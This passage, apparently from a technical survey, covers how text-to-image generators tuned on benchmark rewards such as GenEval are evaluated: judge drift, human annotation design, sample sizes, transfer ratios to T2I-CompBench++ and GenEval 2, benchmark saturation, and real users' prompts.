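*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from several automatic judges and had people rank the resulting models. The rankings used 100 prompts for each of several criteria, including prompt matching, safety and image quality, and largely agreed with the judges' scores on the benchmark's labelled image pairs. That agreement helps with choosing a judge to train on, but a ranking doesn't show how many images are correct, since the best of six images can still have the wrong number of cups.

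### Judges also age without any optimization

A judge can lose accuracy on new images even when no one has optimized them for its score. VQAScore, for example, agrees less with people on images from generators newer than the judge. Kamath and colleagues used Qwen judges released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025 to score the same images from eight generators. The decline began at a different point for each judge, so the cause can't only be that newer generators' images are harder to judge.

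Asking about each part of the prompt separately, as Soft-TIFA does, reduced the decline. Across all eight generators, VQAScore's AUROC was 87.0 with the oldest judge and 92.4 with the newest. Soft-TIFA's was 93.0 and 94.5, so using an outdated judge lowered it much less. However, Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA could drift the same way over a longer period.

A newer judge or separate questions can reduce this kind of drift, but the errors that selection causes need a different remedy. Bhatnagar's VQA judges already used separate questions, and two of the three belonged to the newest of these Qwen generations, yet they still passed a third or more of the selected images that were wrong. To tell the two problems apart, a developer can compare a judge's errors on random base images, tuned images, and images from an untuned generator of the same age. If the errors are high on all three,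 the judge is probably outdated or weak at the skill. If they are high only on the tuned images, optimization is the more likely cause.

Some automatic judges assess a particular skill poorly, regardless of which images they score. For prompts with verbs such as "chasing", Soft-TIFA gave four recent generators an average score of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0.

### How to run a human check

The check should use the same prompts for both models and one randomly chosen image per model for each prompt. People then judge each part of the prompt. Bhatnagar's labellers saw a list of statements, such as "there is a laptop", "the laptop is green" and "the laptop is left of the pizza", and marked each one true or false. An image counted as correct only if every statement was true. Judging each statement separately shows which requirement failed and makes a missing object harder to overlook than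 a single question about the whole prompt does.

Image quality needs a separate question from whether the image matches the prompt. Kamath and colleagues asked whether the objects were well formed. Their instructions include a picture of two dogs, one with two faces, that matches "two dogs" but fails on quality.

Specific wording also makes annotators more consistent. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) compared a generic five-point scale with one that described each level. The described levels raised agreement about prompt matching from 0.07 to 0.26 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Also requiring annotators to pass a short skills test raised it to 0.40.

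Written rules should settle ambiguous cases before labelling starts. Bhatnagar's first two labellers disagreed on 46 of 407 images, mostly over colours. He then wrote rules saying, for example, that an object has a colour if that colour covers most of its visible surface, and that reflections do not count as objects. Position also needs a rule, because studies can reasonably differ on what counts. His labellers accepted "left of" only if one object was beside the other, while Kamath and colleagues accepted an object that was both behind and to the left. The stricter reading would favour a model that learned to place objects side by side.

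Annotators should see the images in random order, without knowing which model produced each one or what any judge decided about it. Tuned images can have a recognisable style, so it is worth testing whether annotators can identify the model even when its name is hidden. Bhatnagar asked one labeller to guess the model behind 48 images, and the labeller got 20 right, no better than chance. He also gave both images for a prompt to the same person, so that a strict or lenient labeller affected both models equally.

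Taking the majority label from three annotators per image is a good standard. If each annotator independently mislabels 10% of images, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Random mistakes shrink the measured difference between two models, so a true gap of 5 points would appear as 4.0 points with one annotator and 4.7 with three. One annotator can be enough when a pilot shows very high agreement. Kamath and colleagues used one per image for GenEval 2 after all three annotators had agreed on 91% of 200 pilot items.

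The number of images depends on the difference that the study needs to detect. For two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, a test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

images per model. To separate 0.85 from 0.90, that is about 680 images, while 0.85 and 0.95 need only about 140. The images should come from different prompts as far as possible, since several images of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the number if their verdicts usually agree. They often don't: in Bhatnagar's first check, people gave the two images different verdicts on 96 of the 398 prompts. His original plan had called for human labels on only 80 prompts. On those, the selected images were 1.3 points behind, with an interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 points ahead, which could not settle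 anything.

With 680 images from each of two models and three annotators per image, the study needs 4,080 judgments. Otani and colleagues recorded a median of 18 seconds per judgment for a simpler task. At that rate, the judgments would take about 20 hours. The results should include the number of annotators per image and how well they agreed. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on image generation and found that 20 included a human evaluation. Only four of those 20 gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported agreement.

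A study large enough to compare two models may still be too small to measure a judge's errors on the tuned one. If 90% of the tuned images are correct, a sample of 680 contains only 68 wrong ones. If the judge passes 10% of those, the 95% interval for that error rate extends about 7 points either way. The quickest way to find more wrong images is to add prompts for the skills where the tuned model fails most often. In Bhatnagar's first check, those were prompts asking for specific numbers of two kinds of object, where people accepted only 18% of the tuned model's images.

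## Testing the tuned model on benchmarks built by others

Human raters confirmed Flow-GRPO's gain on prompts in GenEval's style. To find out whether the gain extends further, researchers usually run the model on another group's benchmark, which changes the prompts, the vocabulary and the scorer all at once. A gain that survives all three changes is hard to attribute to anything the reward and GenEval share. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may not have learned a general skill, the new prompts may also need skills that tuning never covered, or the new scorer may be too weak to detect the improvement.

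A benchmark with a different name may still test similar content. GenEval 2, for example, uses short templated prompts like GenEval's. When Li and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on GenEval 2 with one method, its GenEval score rose from 67.3 to 72.1, but its score on OneIG-Bench, which has richer scenes, fell from 73.1 to 72.6.

### The scorers in T2I-CompBench++

The most detailed transfer results for Flow-GRPO come from *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023). This benchmark has 8,000 prompts in eight categories, with 700 for training and 300 for testing in each. Its vocabulary includes 2,470 nouns and 33 colours, compared with GenEval's 80 object classes and ten colours. It has three main kinds of scorer:

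- For colour, shape and texture, a small visual question answering model called BLIP-VQA checks each object and its attribute separately. Most prompts pair two objects, as in "a red flower and a yellow vase", so the colour category is closer to GenEval's attribute binding than to its single-object colour skill.
- For counting and 2D position (left, right, top, bottom and nearness), an object detector called UniDet finds the objects, and rules check their number or arrangement. For 3D position, such as "in front of" and "behind", the scorer also estimates depth.
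- For non-spatial relations such as "watch" and "hold", there are several options, which *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (2024) lists. One is CLIP similarity. The published scores look like CLIP similarities, since all four models with a score in Liu and colleagues' table fall between 0.313 and 0.320.

Liu and colleagues' scores for three of the seven skills they tested rely on a detector, UniDet. A different detector supplied the reward, but if the tuned model tends to draw objects apart on plain backgrounds, both detectors could find them more easily.

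### Results for the seven skills

Liu and colleagues tested the same GenEval-trained model that scored 0.95 on GenEval.

| Skill | Closest skill in tuning (share of prompts) | Scorer | SD3.5-M | After tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D position | Position (41%) | Detector | 0.285 | 0.545 | +0.260 |
| Counting | Counting (29%) | Detector | 0.593 | 0.675 | +0.082 |
| 3D position | None | Detector and depth | 0.374 | 0.447 | +0.073 |
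| Shape | None | BLIP-VQA | 0.567 | 0.613 | +0.046 |
| Colour | Attribute binding (18%) | BLIP-VQA | 0.799 | 0.838 | +0.039 |
| Non-spatial relations | None | Probably CLIP | 0.315 | 0.320 | +0.005 |
| Texture | None | BLIP-VQA | 0.734 | 0.724 | −0.010 |

Some of these changes could be chance. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 2.4 points, or somewhat less when both models get the same prompts. On that assumption, the gains on counting and both kinds of position are clear. The gains on colour and shape are less than twice the standard error, and the drop on texture is well within it. (CLIP similarities vary much less, so this estimate does not apply to non-spatial relations.)

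2D position improved the most, and it was also the skill trained the most. The new prompts add people and many other objects and use different wording, such as "on the left of". Huang and colleagues also wrote contrasting pairs of directional prompts by swapping the nouns, for example a girl to the left of a horse and a horse to the left of a girl. A model that draws the same arrangement for both would fail one prompt in each pair. However, three of the seven relations in this category ("next to", "near" and "on the side of") specify no direction. A model that had only learned to draw two separate objects could improve on those, so separate scores for the directional prompts would be stronger evidence.

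The smaller gain on counting makes sense, because few of the benchmark's counting prompts resemble the ones used to tune Flow-GRPO. The tuning prompts specified two to four objects of one class. The benchmark's quantities run from one to eight, and about 70% of its counting prompts combine two or more kinds of object, as in "four swans and two suitcases".

The tuned model improved on 3D position and shape without being trained directly on either. One likely reason is that it draws both requested objects far more reliably, which helps with any prompt that names two. But texture prompts also name two objects, and texture did not improve, so this can't be the whole explanation.

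The type of scorer could also explain the pattern. The three detector-scored skills gained 26, 8 and 7 points, while two of the BLIP-VQA skills gained 5 and 4 points and the third lost 1. The table can't separate the effect of the scorer from the effect of practice, because two of the detector-scored skills made up 70% of the tuning prompts. For position, Bhatnagar's human labels show a very large real gain on GenEval-style prompts, so a large part of the gain here is probably real too. For counting and 3D position, scoring the same images with a VQA judge would help separate the two explanations.

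A high GenEval score does not always carry over even to a similar test. Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images token by token, scores 0.79 on GenEval's position prompts but only 0.157 on 2D position in T2I-CompBench++. Untuned SD3.5-M scores 0.24 on the GenEval prompts and 0.285 on T2I-CompBench++. Differences in protocol may contribute, but they would have to be unusually large to reverse the order of the two models. Flow-GRPO's tuned model has the highest score on both tests.

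### Calculating a transfer ratio

Gains in points are hard to compare when one benchmark leaves more room for improvement than the other. A transfer ratio expresses each gain as a share of the remaining headroom, which is the distance from the base model's score to a perfect score. If the scores before and after tuning are $a_0$ and $a_1$ on the first benchmark and $b_0$ and $b_1$ on the second, the ratio is

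$$R = \frac{(b_1-b_0)/(1-b_0)}{(a_1-a_0)/(1-a_0)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that tuning closed the same share of the gap on both benchmarks, and 0 means that nothing transferred.

The position score on GenEval rose from 0.24 to 0.99, closing 99% of the gap to a perfect score (0.75 of 0.76). The 2D position score on T2I-CompBench++ rose by 0.260 out of a possible 0.715, closing 36% of the gap. The share of the gap closed on T2I-CompBench++ was about 0.37 times the share closed on GenEval.

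For colour, the closest match on GenEval is attribute binding, which rose from 0.52 to 0.86 and closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. Colour on T2I-CompBench++ closed 19% of its gap, so the ratio is 0.27. Using GenEval's single-object colour skill instead, which closed 58%, gives a ratio of 0.33. Position gained nearly seven times as many points as colour on T2I-CompBench++, but the ratios are much closer because colour had less room to improve.

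The table adds counting and two overall results from other studies. Wang and Ying measured first-attempt scores on GenEval 2, and Wan and colleagues tested their GenEval-tuned FUDOKI model on the longer prompts of DPG-Bench.

| First benchmark → second benchmark | Gap closed on first | Gap closed on second | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval position → T2I-CompBench++ 2D position | 99% | 36% | 0.37 |
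| GenEval attribute binding → T2I-CompBench++ colour | 71% | 19% | 0.27 |
| GenEval counting → T2I-CompBench++ counting | 90% | 20% | 0.23 |
| GenEval overall → GenEval 2 overall | 86% | 7% | 0.08 |
| GenEval overall → DPG-Bench overall (FUDOKI) | 82% | 0% | 0 |

These ratios have a serious weakness because the formula assumes a perfect model would score 1 on both benchmarks. GenEval reports the share of images that pass, but T2I-CompBench++ averages graded scores, and even correct images may score below 1. If correct images averaged only 0.80 under the 2D position scorer, the headroom would be 0.515 instead of 0.715, and the ratio would rise from 0.37 to 0.51.

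The choice of maximum matters even more for CLIP similarity. The gain on non-spatial relations closes 0.7% of the gap to a maximum of 1. If excellent images scored only 0.35, the same gain would close 14% of the gap to that score. A developer can estimate the real maximum by scoring images that people have judged correct.

Sampling error also matters more for some skills than others. With the standard error of 2.4 points assumed above, one standard error either way moves the colour ratio from 0.27 to 0.10 or 0.44. A ranking of skills by transfer ratio therefore needs an interval for each ratio.

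### Why longer prompts show less transfer

The ratio on GenEval 2 is low partly because its scorer takes the geometric mean of the scores for a prompt's parts, which behaves roughly like the chance that every part is right. Suppose a prompt has five independent parts and a model draws each one correctly 70% of the time. All five are right in $0.70^5$, or 17%, of images. If tuning raises each part to 75%, all five are right in 24% of images. Tuning has then closed 17% of the gap to a perfect score on each part, but only 8% of the gap on whole prompts. Scores for the separate parts would measure transfer more fairly, although users who want the whole prompt satisfied still get only the smaller improvement.

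FUDOKI's flat result on DPG-Bench could come from the length of the prompts, their subject matter or the scoring. A developer could separate these by changing one thing at a time, starting by scoring the existing GenEval images with DPG-Bench's judge. If the GenEval gain disappears, the scoring is probably the cause. If it remains, the developer could shorten the DPG-Bench prompts to two objects each. A gain on the shortened prompts would suggest that length was the cause, and no gain would suggest subject matter or wording.

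### One reward, several rewards and distillation

A developer who wants broader improvement might train on several rewards at once. *Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate teachers. Three of the teachers are official Flow-GRPO checkpoints, tuned separately on GenEval, text rendering and PickScore. The student generates its own images, and at each step it learns to match the velocity that the teacher for that type of prompt predicts. A fourth teacher, tuned largely for image quality, keeps the student's images from deteriorating.

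Training on mixed rewards reduced the GenEval gain. As Fang and colleagues added rewards for text, preference and image quality in turn, the GenEval score fell from 0.94 to 0.89, 0.82 and 0.73. They attribute the drop to updates for different tasks pushing the shared weights in conflicting directions.

The table compares results on GenEval and text accuracy with results on five skills from T2I-CompBench++. The "merged start" model combines the teachers' weights.

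| Training of SD3.5-M | GenEval | Text | Colour | Shape | Texture | 3D position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.799 | 0.567 | 0.734 | 0.374 | 0.593 |
| GenEval reward only | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.838 | 0.613 | 0.724 | 0.447 | 0.675 |
| Mixed rewards | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.797 | 0.580 | 0.739 | 0.368 | 0.639 |
| Mixed rewards from merged start | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.741 | 0.402 | 0.627 |
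| Distillation from merged start | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.830 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.457 | 0.684 |

(The T2I-CompBench++ scores for the GenEval-only model are those of Liu and colleagues, and Fang and colleagues' baseline matches theirs to four decimals, so they probably copied it.)

Mixing rewards did not make the improvement more general. The mixed-reward model gained 10 points on GenEval and an average of 1.1 on the five other skills, where nearly all the gain came from counting. Starting from the merged model gave gains of 21 and 2.1 points. The GenEval-only model gained 31 and 4.6 points, and the distilled model gained 30 and 5.5. Across these four models, larger GenEval gains generally came with larger gains on the other skills. The same pattern holds for the three BLIP-VQA skills alone, where the average gains were, in the same order, 0.5, 1.4, 2.5 and 3.5 points.

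This is evidence against the idea that the highest GenEval scores come only from fitting the detector, since BLIP-VQA doesn't use one. But the comparison covers only four models, each apparently trained once, and another mix of rewards might transfer better. Fang and colleagues' table also omits 2D position, the skill that changed most in Liu and colleagues' results.

Distillation preserved the specialists' abilities much better than mixed rewards did. But the student still depends indirectly on GenEval's detector, because it learns composition from a teacher trained on the detector's outputs. It may therefore copy the teacher's tendencies along with its skills.

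### Tuning on an unrelated reward and testing on GenEval

The reverse design tunes the generator on a reward unconnected to GenEval and uses GenEval as the outside test. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) first examined why ordinary preference rewards might do badly here. They gave reward models an image with one true and one false caption. On a test of positions, PickScore scored the true caption higher 50.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Tuning on a reward that can't distinguish "left" from "right" is unlikely to teach a generator the difference, which may help explain why the PickScore-tuned checkpoint scores below the base model on GenEval.

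Most preference data consists of two images for one prompt, so a reward model can often predict people's choice from style alone. Su and colleagues added pairs that have one image and two captions, one true and one false. The false caption might reverse a position or change a count by one. Because both captions describe the same image, the model can't use style to tell which is true. These pairs made up about 24% of the training data. The resulting reward model scored the true caption higher on 92.2% of the position tests, compared with 73.2% for a version trained without the caption pairs.

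They then tuned SD3.5-M on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of user prompts with human preferences. After 50 training iterations with the new reward model, the generator scored 61.5% on GenEval. With the reward model trained without caption pairs, the generator's score fell from about 46% after 10 iterations to about 39% after 50. The two reward models used the same architecture and preference data, so the final difference of about 22 points most likely comes from the caption pairs.

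The advantage also appeared on T2I-CompBench++, where Su and colleagues tested the same generators on 300 prompts each for colour, position and counting, scored with BLIP-VQA and UniDet. Their reward gave the highest average of those they compared, with the clearest lead on position and counting. The version without caption pairs did worse on all three skills. Tuning used neither benchmark's prompts nor its scorer, so the advantage is unlikely to come from a better fit to one particular detector. The design is still loosely linked to both benchmarks, because the researchers chose caption pairs that teach counting, position and colour, and some pairs use COCO photographs.

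The 61.5% is below the usual 63% for untuned SD3.5-M. Su and colleagues used 10 generation steps and no guidance, partly because the base model draws poorly under those settings. Their experiment shows that tuning with one reward improves composition more than tuning with another, but some of that gain may only replace what guidance normally provides. Testing the base and tuned models with 40 steps and guidance would show how much of the gain remains under normal use.

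## Moving to harder benchmarks when the old one is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the models being compared all score so close to the maximum that their differences are within the measurement error. GenEval has reached that point for strong generators. In the audit by Kamath and colleagues, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images that Qwen-Image, Bagel, Flux.1-dev and Gemini generated from rewritten prompts. The standard error of that 1.9-point gap is about 1.2 points, so even the difference between the best and worst models could be due to chance.

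Even with a better scorer, GenEval's 553 prompts would be too few to separate a model at 95% from one at 96%, which takes about 6,700 images per model by the usual sample-size formula. The detector's scores for the four generators still span nearly 8 points, with Qwen-Image first and Flux last. But people accepted slightly more of Flux's images than of Qwen-Image's, so most of that spread must come from the detector's errors.

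Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models are being tested. People would probably accept about 70% of the untuned SD3.5-M's GenEval images. GenEval can therefore still show whether tuning improves a model of that size, but not whether the tuned model has caught up with Gemini.

### GenEval 2's prompts

A replacement benchmark has to be hard for generators but easy for the judge, and these aims conflict because crowded scenes are difficult for both. GenEval 2, by Kamath and colleagues, keeps GenEval's templates but makes the prompts longer. It has 800 prompts, 100 at each length from 3 to 10 parts. A part is an object, attribute, number or relation, and the words "a" and "and" do not count.

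| Kind of part | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 40 | 20 from COCO and 20 others, such as flamingo, croissant and violin |
| Attributes | 18 | nine colours, five materials, and patterns or finishes such as striped and sparkling |
| Relations | 9 | left of, right of, on top of, under, in front of, behind, chasing, playing with, jumping over |
| Numbers | 6 | two to seven |

The templates combine these at random, except that only animals can chase, play or jump. For example, a prompt can describe a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo, but not the bagel chasing the flamingo.

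The prompt "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven parts: four, white, bicycles, in front of, three, plastic and cows. Flux drew white bicycles in front of plastic cows but got both numbers wrong. The VQA judge gave each number a probability of almost zero and each of the other five parts 0.99. The arithmetic mean of the seven probabilities is 0.71, and the geometric mean is 0.01.

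For the human scores, annotators marked every part of 400 images from each generator. The table shows the results with rewritten prompts.

| Generator | GenEval, whole prompts | GenEval 2, parts | GenEval 2, whole prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-large | 92.8% | 69.7% | 19.0% |
| Bagel | 95.1% | 76.8% | 22.3% |
| Flux.1-dev | 95.3% | 80.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 96.7% | 84.4% | 32.3% |
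| Qwen-Image | 94.8% | 85.3% | 35.8% |

Qwen-Image and Bagel were level on GenEval but are 13.5 points apart on GenEval 2, about four times the standard error. The 3.5-point gap between Qwen-Image and Gemini is still within the noise.

The harder prompts are also harder to score automatically. Some GenEval 2 prompts ask for six or seven objects, and Bhatnagar's judges could not reliably count that many. One of those judges is the same model that GenEval 2 uses as its scorer. The human scores avoid this problem, but automatic scores on those prompts are less reliable, and so are rewards based on them.

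### Why most parts can be right while most prompts fail

On GenEval 2, Qwen-Image gets 85.3% of individual parts right, but gets every part of a prompt right in only 35.8% of images. Much of this gap comes from multiplying probabilities. If each part were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all the parts would be right in $0.85^5$, or 44%, of images for a five-part prompt, and in 20% for a ten-part prompt. Averaged over GenEval 2's eight prompt lengths, independent parts at 85.3% would give 38%.

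The scores by prompt length show where this explanation fails. Kamath and colleagues report them for the original prompts, on which Gemini got 84.4% of parts right and Qwen-Image 82.0%. The predictions below assume that each model gets each part right independently, at those rates.

| Parts in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, predicted | 60% | 51% | 43% | 36% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 18% |
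| Gemini, judged by people | 58% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Qwen-Image, predicted | 55% | 45% | 37% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen-Image, judged by people | 58% | 46% | 40% | 34% | 10% | 20% | 4% | 2% |

Each human evaluation score comes from 50 images, so individual scores are noisy. The predictions fit well up to six parts. From seven to ten parts, Gemini averages 13.5% instead of the predicted 24%, and Qwen-Image 9% instead of 19%. Those differences are too large to be chance.

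The shortfall on long prompts is too large to be explained by their having more numbers and relations, which are the hardest parts. The prompt "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten parts. Gemini's average accuracy is 99% for objects, 91% for attributes, 87% for verbs, and 70% for both numbers and positions. Multiplying the rates for the ten parts gives an expected success rate of 22%, but Gemini succeeded on only 4% of ten-part prompts. The individual parts must therefore become harder to draw as prompts grow, as Vatsa and colleagues suggested in arguing that requirements interfere with each other.

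A third object is a likely cause. Under the template, a two-object prompt can have at most seven parts (two numbers, two attributes, two objects and one relation), so every prompt with eight or more parts includes a third object. Comparing two-object and three-object prompts of the same length would test this.

The longest prompts have the opposite problem to saturation. A prompt that every generator fails almost every time separates models no better than one they always pass. Flux, for example, got none of its images right on prompts with eight or more parts. For whole-prompt scores, most of the separation between models currently comes from prompts with three to six parts.

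### What other successors add

Other groups have widened the range of content instead of increasing the number of parts. Kamath and colleagues list GenEval++ and TIIF-Bench as benchmarks that add verbs and whole scenes, and OneIG-Bench as one that tests knowledge and reasoning. TIIF-Bench uses GPT-4o as its judge. For OneIG-Bench, a language model writes questions and a scoring guide for each prompt. Kamath and colleagues advise against judges like GPT-4o because the developer can change or withdraw the model, and then nobody can reproduce the old scores.

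*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) broadens the prompts the most. It has 4,000 prompts, half in Chinese and half in English, and half of each set tests text written inside the image. Liang and colleagues collected the prompts separately in each language instead of translating them, so they reflect how each group writes prompts. In the general set, about a fifth of the English prompts say that something should be absent, while over a third of the Chinese ones name a style. Every prompt is tagged so that users can see which skills a model lacks. Vision-language models judge how well each image matches its prompt and how appealing it looks, and text-recognition software helps check written words. Liang and colleagues report that these scores correlate strongly with human perception.

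*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generators can follow prompts that rule something out, a skill GenEval doesn't cover. Its 4,800 prompts include matched pairs such as "a glass cup" and "a non-glass cup". The object has to appear in both cases, so a generator can't pass by leaving it out.

Elfatairy and colleagues score the images with a newer detector and fixed rules, and they checked this scorer more thoroughly than most. Three people labelled each of 600 images. The scorer's agreement with the majority label was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.66 for a single annotator against the other two. The best of eight vision-language judges reached 0.74, but its agreement fell to 0.67 when the questions contained the negation ("is the bench non-wooden?"). The scorer's 0.72 may be slightly too high, because they set some of its thresholds on 140 of the labelled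 images.

The best of eleven models passed 31.4% of the time. On prompts with a single colour, accuracy averaged 85% when the prompt requested the colour and 31% when it excluded it. FLUX.2-dev had the highest score on single positive statements (76.3%), but Janus-Pro-7B beat it on negated ones (54.8% against 42.6%). The comparison on negated statements is hard to interpret because a model that ignores the word "non-red" will still sometimes draw a blue cup, and the benchmark has no neutral prompt to show how often. Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to later work.

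This benchmark would be a demanding test of transfer for a model tuned on GenEval. But its rules are fully automatic and use COCO objects, so someone could turn them into a reward as easily as GenEval's.

### Training on GenEval 2

GenEval 2 has already become a training target. Its paper appeared in December 2025. By June 2026, Ping, Zhou and colleagues had generated 20,000 training prompts from its official template, tuned generators on its score and tested them on the official 800 prompts (*Flow-DPPO*, 2026). Training and testing shared templates, vocabulary and scoring, as they did for Flow-GRPO.

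Some test prompts may also appear word for word in the training set. A prompt with one number, one attribute and one object, such as "two metal toys", has only $6 \times 18 \times 40 = 4{,}320$ possible versions. If 2,500 of the training prompts had that form, they would cover over two-fifths of those versions, probably including some test prompts unless the developers removed them. Ten-part prompts have so many possible versions that chance repeats are negligible.

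Flow-DPPO changes how training limits each update. It blocks an update only when the model has already moved too far from its previous version and the update would move it further. The table gives scores for models tuned on several rewards at once.

| Generator | Before tuning | Flow-GRPO | Flow-DPPO | Flow-DPPO with a different sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | 12.4 | 39.9 | 48.1 | 51.6 |
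| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 25.4 | 46.8 | 57.7 | 55.2 |

The untuned SD3.5-M score is low compared with other measurements. Li and colleagues measured 19.6 and Wang and Ying measured 18.0, so differences in protocol probably account for several points of the gain.

Ping and colleagues also tested the models on prompts from the PickScore dataset, and CLIP score, PickScore and HPSv2 all rose. For SD3.5-M with the different sampler, PickScore went from 19.99 to 22.51. However, these three measures were apparently among the rewards in these runs, so only the prompts were new.

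The runs that used GenEval 2 as the only reward are more informative because the other measures had no part in training. On the PickScore prompts, those measures rose at first and then declined under every method, though they declined less under Flow-DPPO. Ping and colleagues interpret the decline as overfitting to GenEval 2.

*CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) separates training from testing more carefully. It trains on 1,024 new prompts, none of which matched a test prompt even after the text was normalised, and its settings were chosen on 256 other prompts. Qwen3-VL-8B with GenEval 2's scoring method still produced both the reward and the test scores. CAST gives each part of the prompt its own advantage and applies it to the region of the image that the judge model attended to when checking for that part.

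| Generator and benchmark | Before tuning | Flow-GRPO, same reward | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, GenEval 2 | 83.2 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, GenEval 2 | 78.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image-Bench | 52.8 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, Qwen-Image-Bench | 50.7 | 50.7 | 51.3 |

These GenEval 2 scores look far higher than Flow-DPPO's, but they are probably averages over parts, while Flow-DPPO's are probably geometric means. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, Gemini scored 82.8 by the average and 44.6 by the geometric mean.

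Qwen-Image-Bench covers general image quality and was not used in the reward. CAST's gains on it are only about 0.6 points, but they exceed the variation between image seeds and show that the training did not lower quality. Each method apparently had a single training run, so variation between runs could still affect these results.

Yu and Lu put most weight on a subset of 50 hard prompts, where CAST's gain was 1.93 times Flow-GRPO's for FLUX.2-dev and 3.07 times for Qwen-Image-2512. On all 800 prompts, the ratios are about 2.0 and 1.8, so CAST's relative advantage is larger on the hard subset only for Qwen-Image-2512. Ratios of small gains on 50 prompts are also unstable.

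The way they chose the subset limits what it can show. They generated 64 images per prompt with FLUX.2-dev, kept the 100 prompts whose scores varied most, and took the 50 with the lowest average scores. This removed prompts on which the base model always failed and left mostly prompts that it sometimes drew well, so the subset can reveal sharpening but provides little evidence about unlocking. The judge's scores also determined which prompts were selected, so some may be "hard" only because the judge marks correct images as wrong.

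The subset was built because part of GenEval 2 is already saturated. FLUX.2-dev scored at least 0.95 on 150 of the 800 prompts before any tuning.

### High scores without training

A generator can also gain a lot on GenEval 2 without any tuning. Mun and colleagues raised FLUX.2-Klein-9B from 34.2 to 71.5 with EPIC, their method of checking images and then editing or redrawing them. That score is higher than any tuned model's in Ping and colleagues' table, but it took an average of 13.6 image generations or edits per prompt. Comparisons of GenEval 2 scores therefore have to state how many attempts each system had.

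The gain shrank on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts without GenEval 2's fixed template. Mun and colleagues had people compare 800 pairs of images for these prompts. On how well the images matched the prompt, people preferred EPIC's image between 46.7% and 54.1% of the time, depending on the alternative, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One reason may be that EPIC fits GenEval 2's sentence forms better, even though it was never trained on them. It first translates the prompt into a list of checks, and an audit by GPT-5.6 Sol found that the list was complete for 97.6% of GenEval 2 prompts but only 73.5% of DrawBench prompts.

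### Keeping a test useful, and what it costs

Keeping the test prompts private protects only their exact wording. Yu and Lu excluded every test prompt from training, but their training still used the same judge and the same kind of prompt as the test. To achieve more, the organisers would have to keep the templates and word lists private too. Running the test takes little computing time. At the 1.75 seconds that Bhatnagar measured for one SD3.5-M image, four images for each of 800 prompts take about an hour and a half. The larger drawbacks are that an outside body has to run every model and that other researchers can't inspect the failures. Kamath and colleagues could trace GenEval's errors to dining tables and toothbrushes because the prompts were public. Companies that offer their generators only as an online service would also see the private prompts as they arrived.

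Changing the judge from time to time takes little computing time if developers keep their images. GenEval 2's 800 prompts have 5,200 parts. At the speeds Elfatairy and colleagues measured, Qwen3-VL-8B would answer that many questions in about 9 minutes and the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 in about an hour. But new scores are not comparable with old ones until someone rescores the earlier models' images, and each new judge needs checking against human judgments. A new judge may also share errors with the one that supplied the reward.

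Periodic human audits find errors that the automatic judges share. The judgments in the GenEval audit would take about 116 hours at the speed Otani and colleagues recorded for a simpler task. Auditing one new model on 400 images would take under 7 hours if marking all the parts of an image takes a minute, but each newly tuned model needs its own sample.

The most direct remedy is to stop counting a benchmark as a test for any model trained on it. *DiffusionNFT* and *GuidanceNFT* apply a mild version of this rule by greying out such scores, which readers can still use to compare training methods. The rule is easy to apply to a published training recipe, but it depends on developers disclosing their rewards. It also has to cover the benchmark's judge and templates as well as its prompts, or CAST would be exempt because its prompts are new. The main expense is replacing a benchmark soon after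 it becomes a popular reward. For GenEval 2, the human study alone covered about 5,600 images, and other groups were training on the benchmark within six months.

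## Testing on prompts from real users and in preference arenas

Few people type prompts like GenEval's "a photo of a bench left of a bear". For most users, a gain on such prompts matters only if it extends to the prompts they write and they like the resulting images. Researchers can test this by using prompts from real users and asking people to choose between pairs of images.

### What people type

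*A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) examined logs from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and an earlier model. Of the 50 most frequent terms, 25 described the form of the picture ("detailed", "cinematic", "oil") and only 9 described its subject. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2023) found a similar imbalance in prompts from Lexica, a search site for Stable Diffusion images. On average, the subject took up 56 of a prompt's 237 characters, and 11 modifiers made up the rest.

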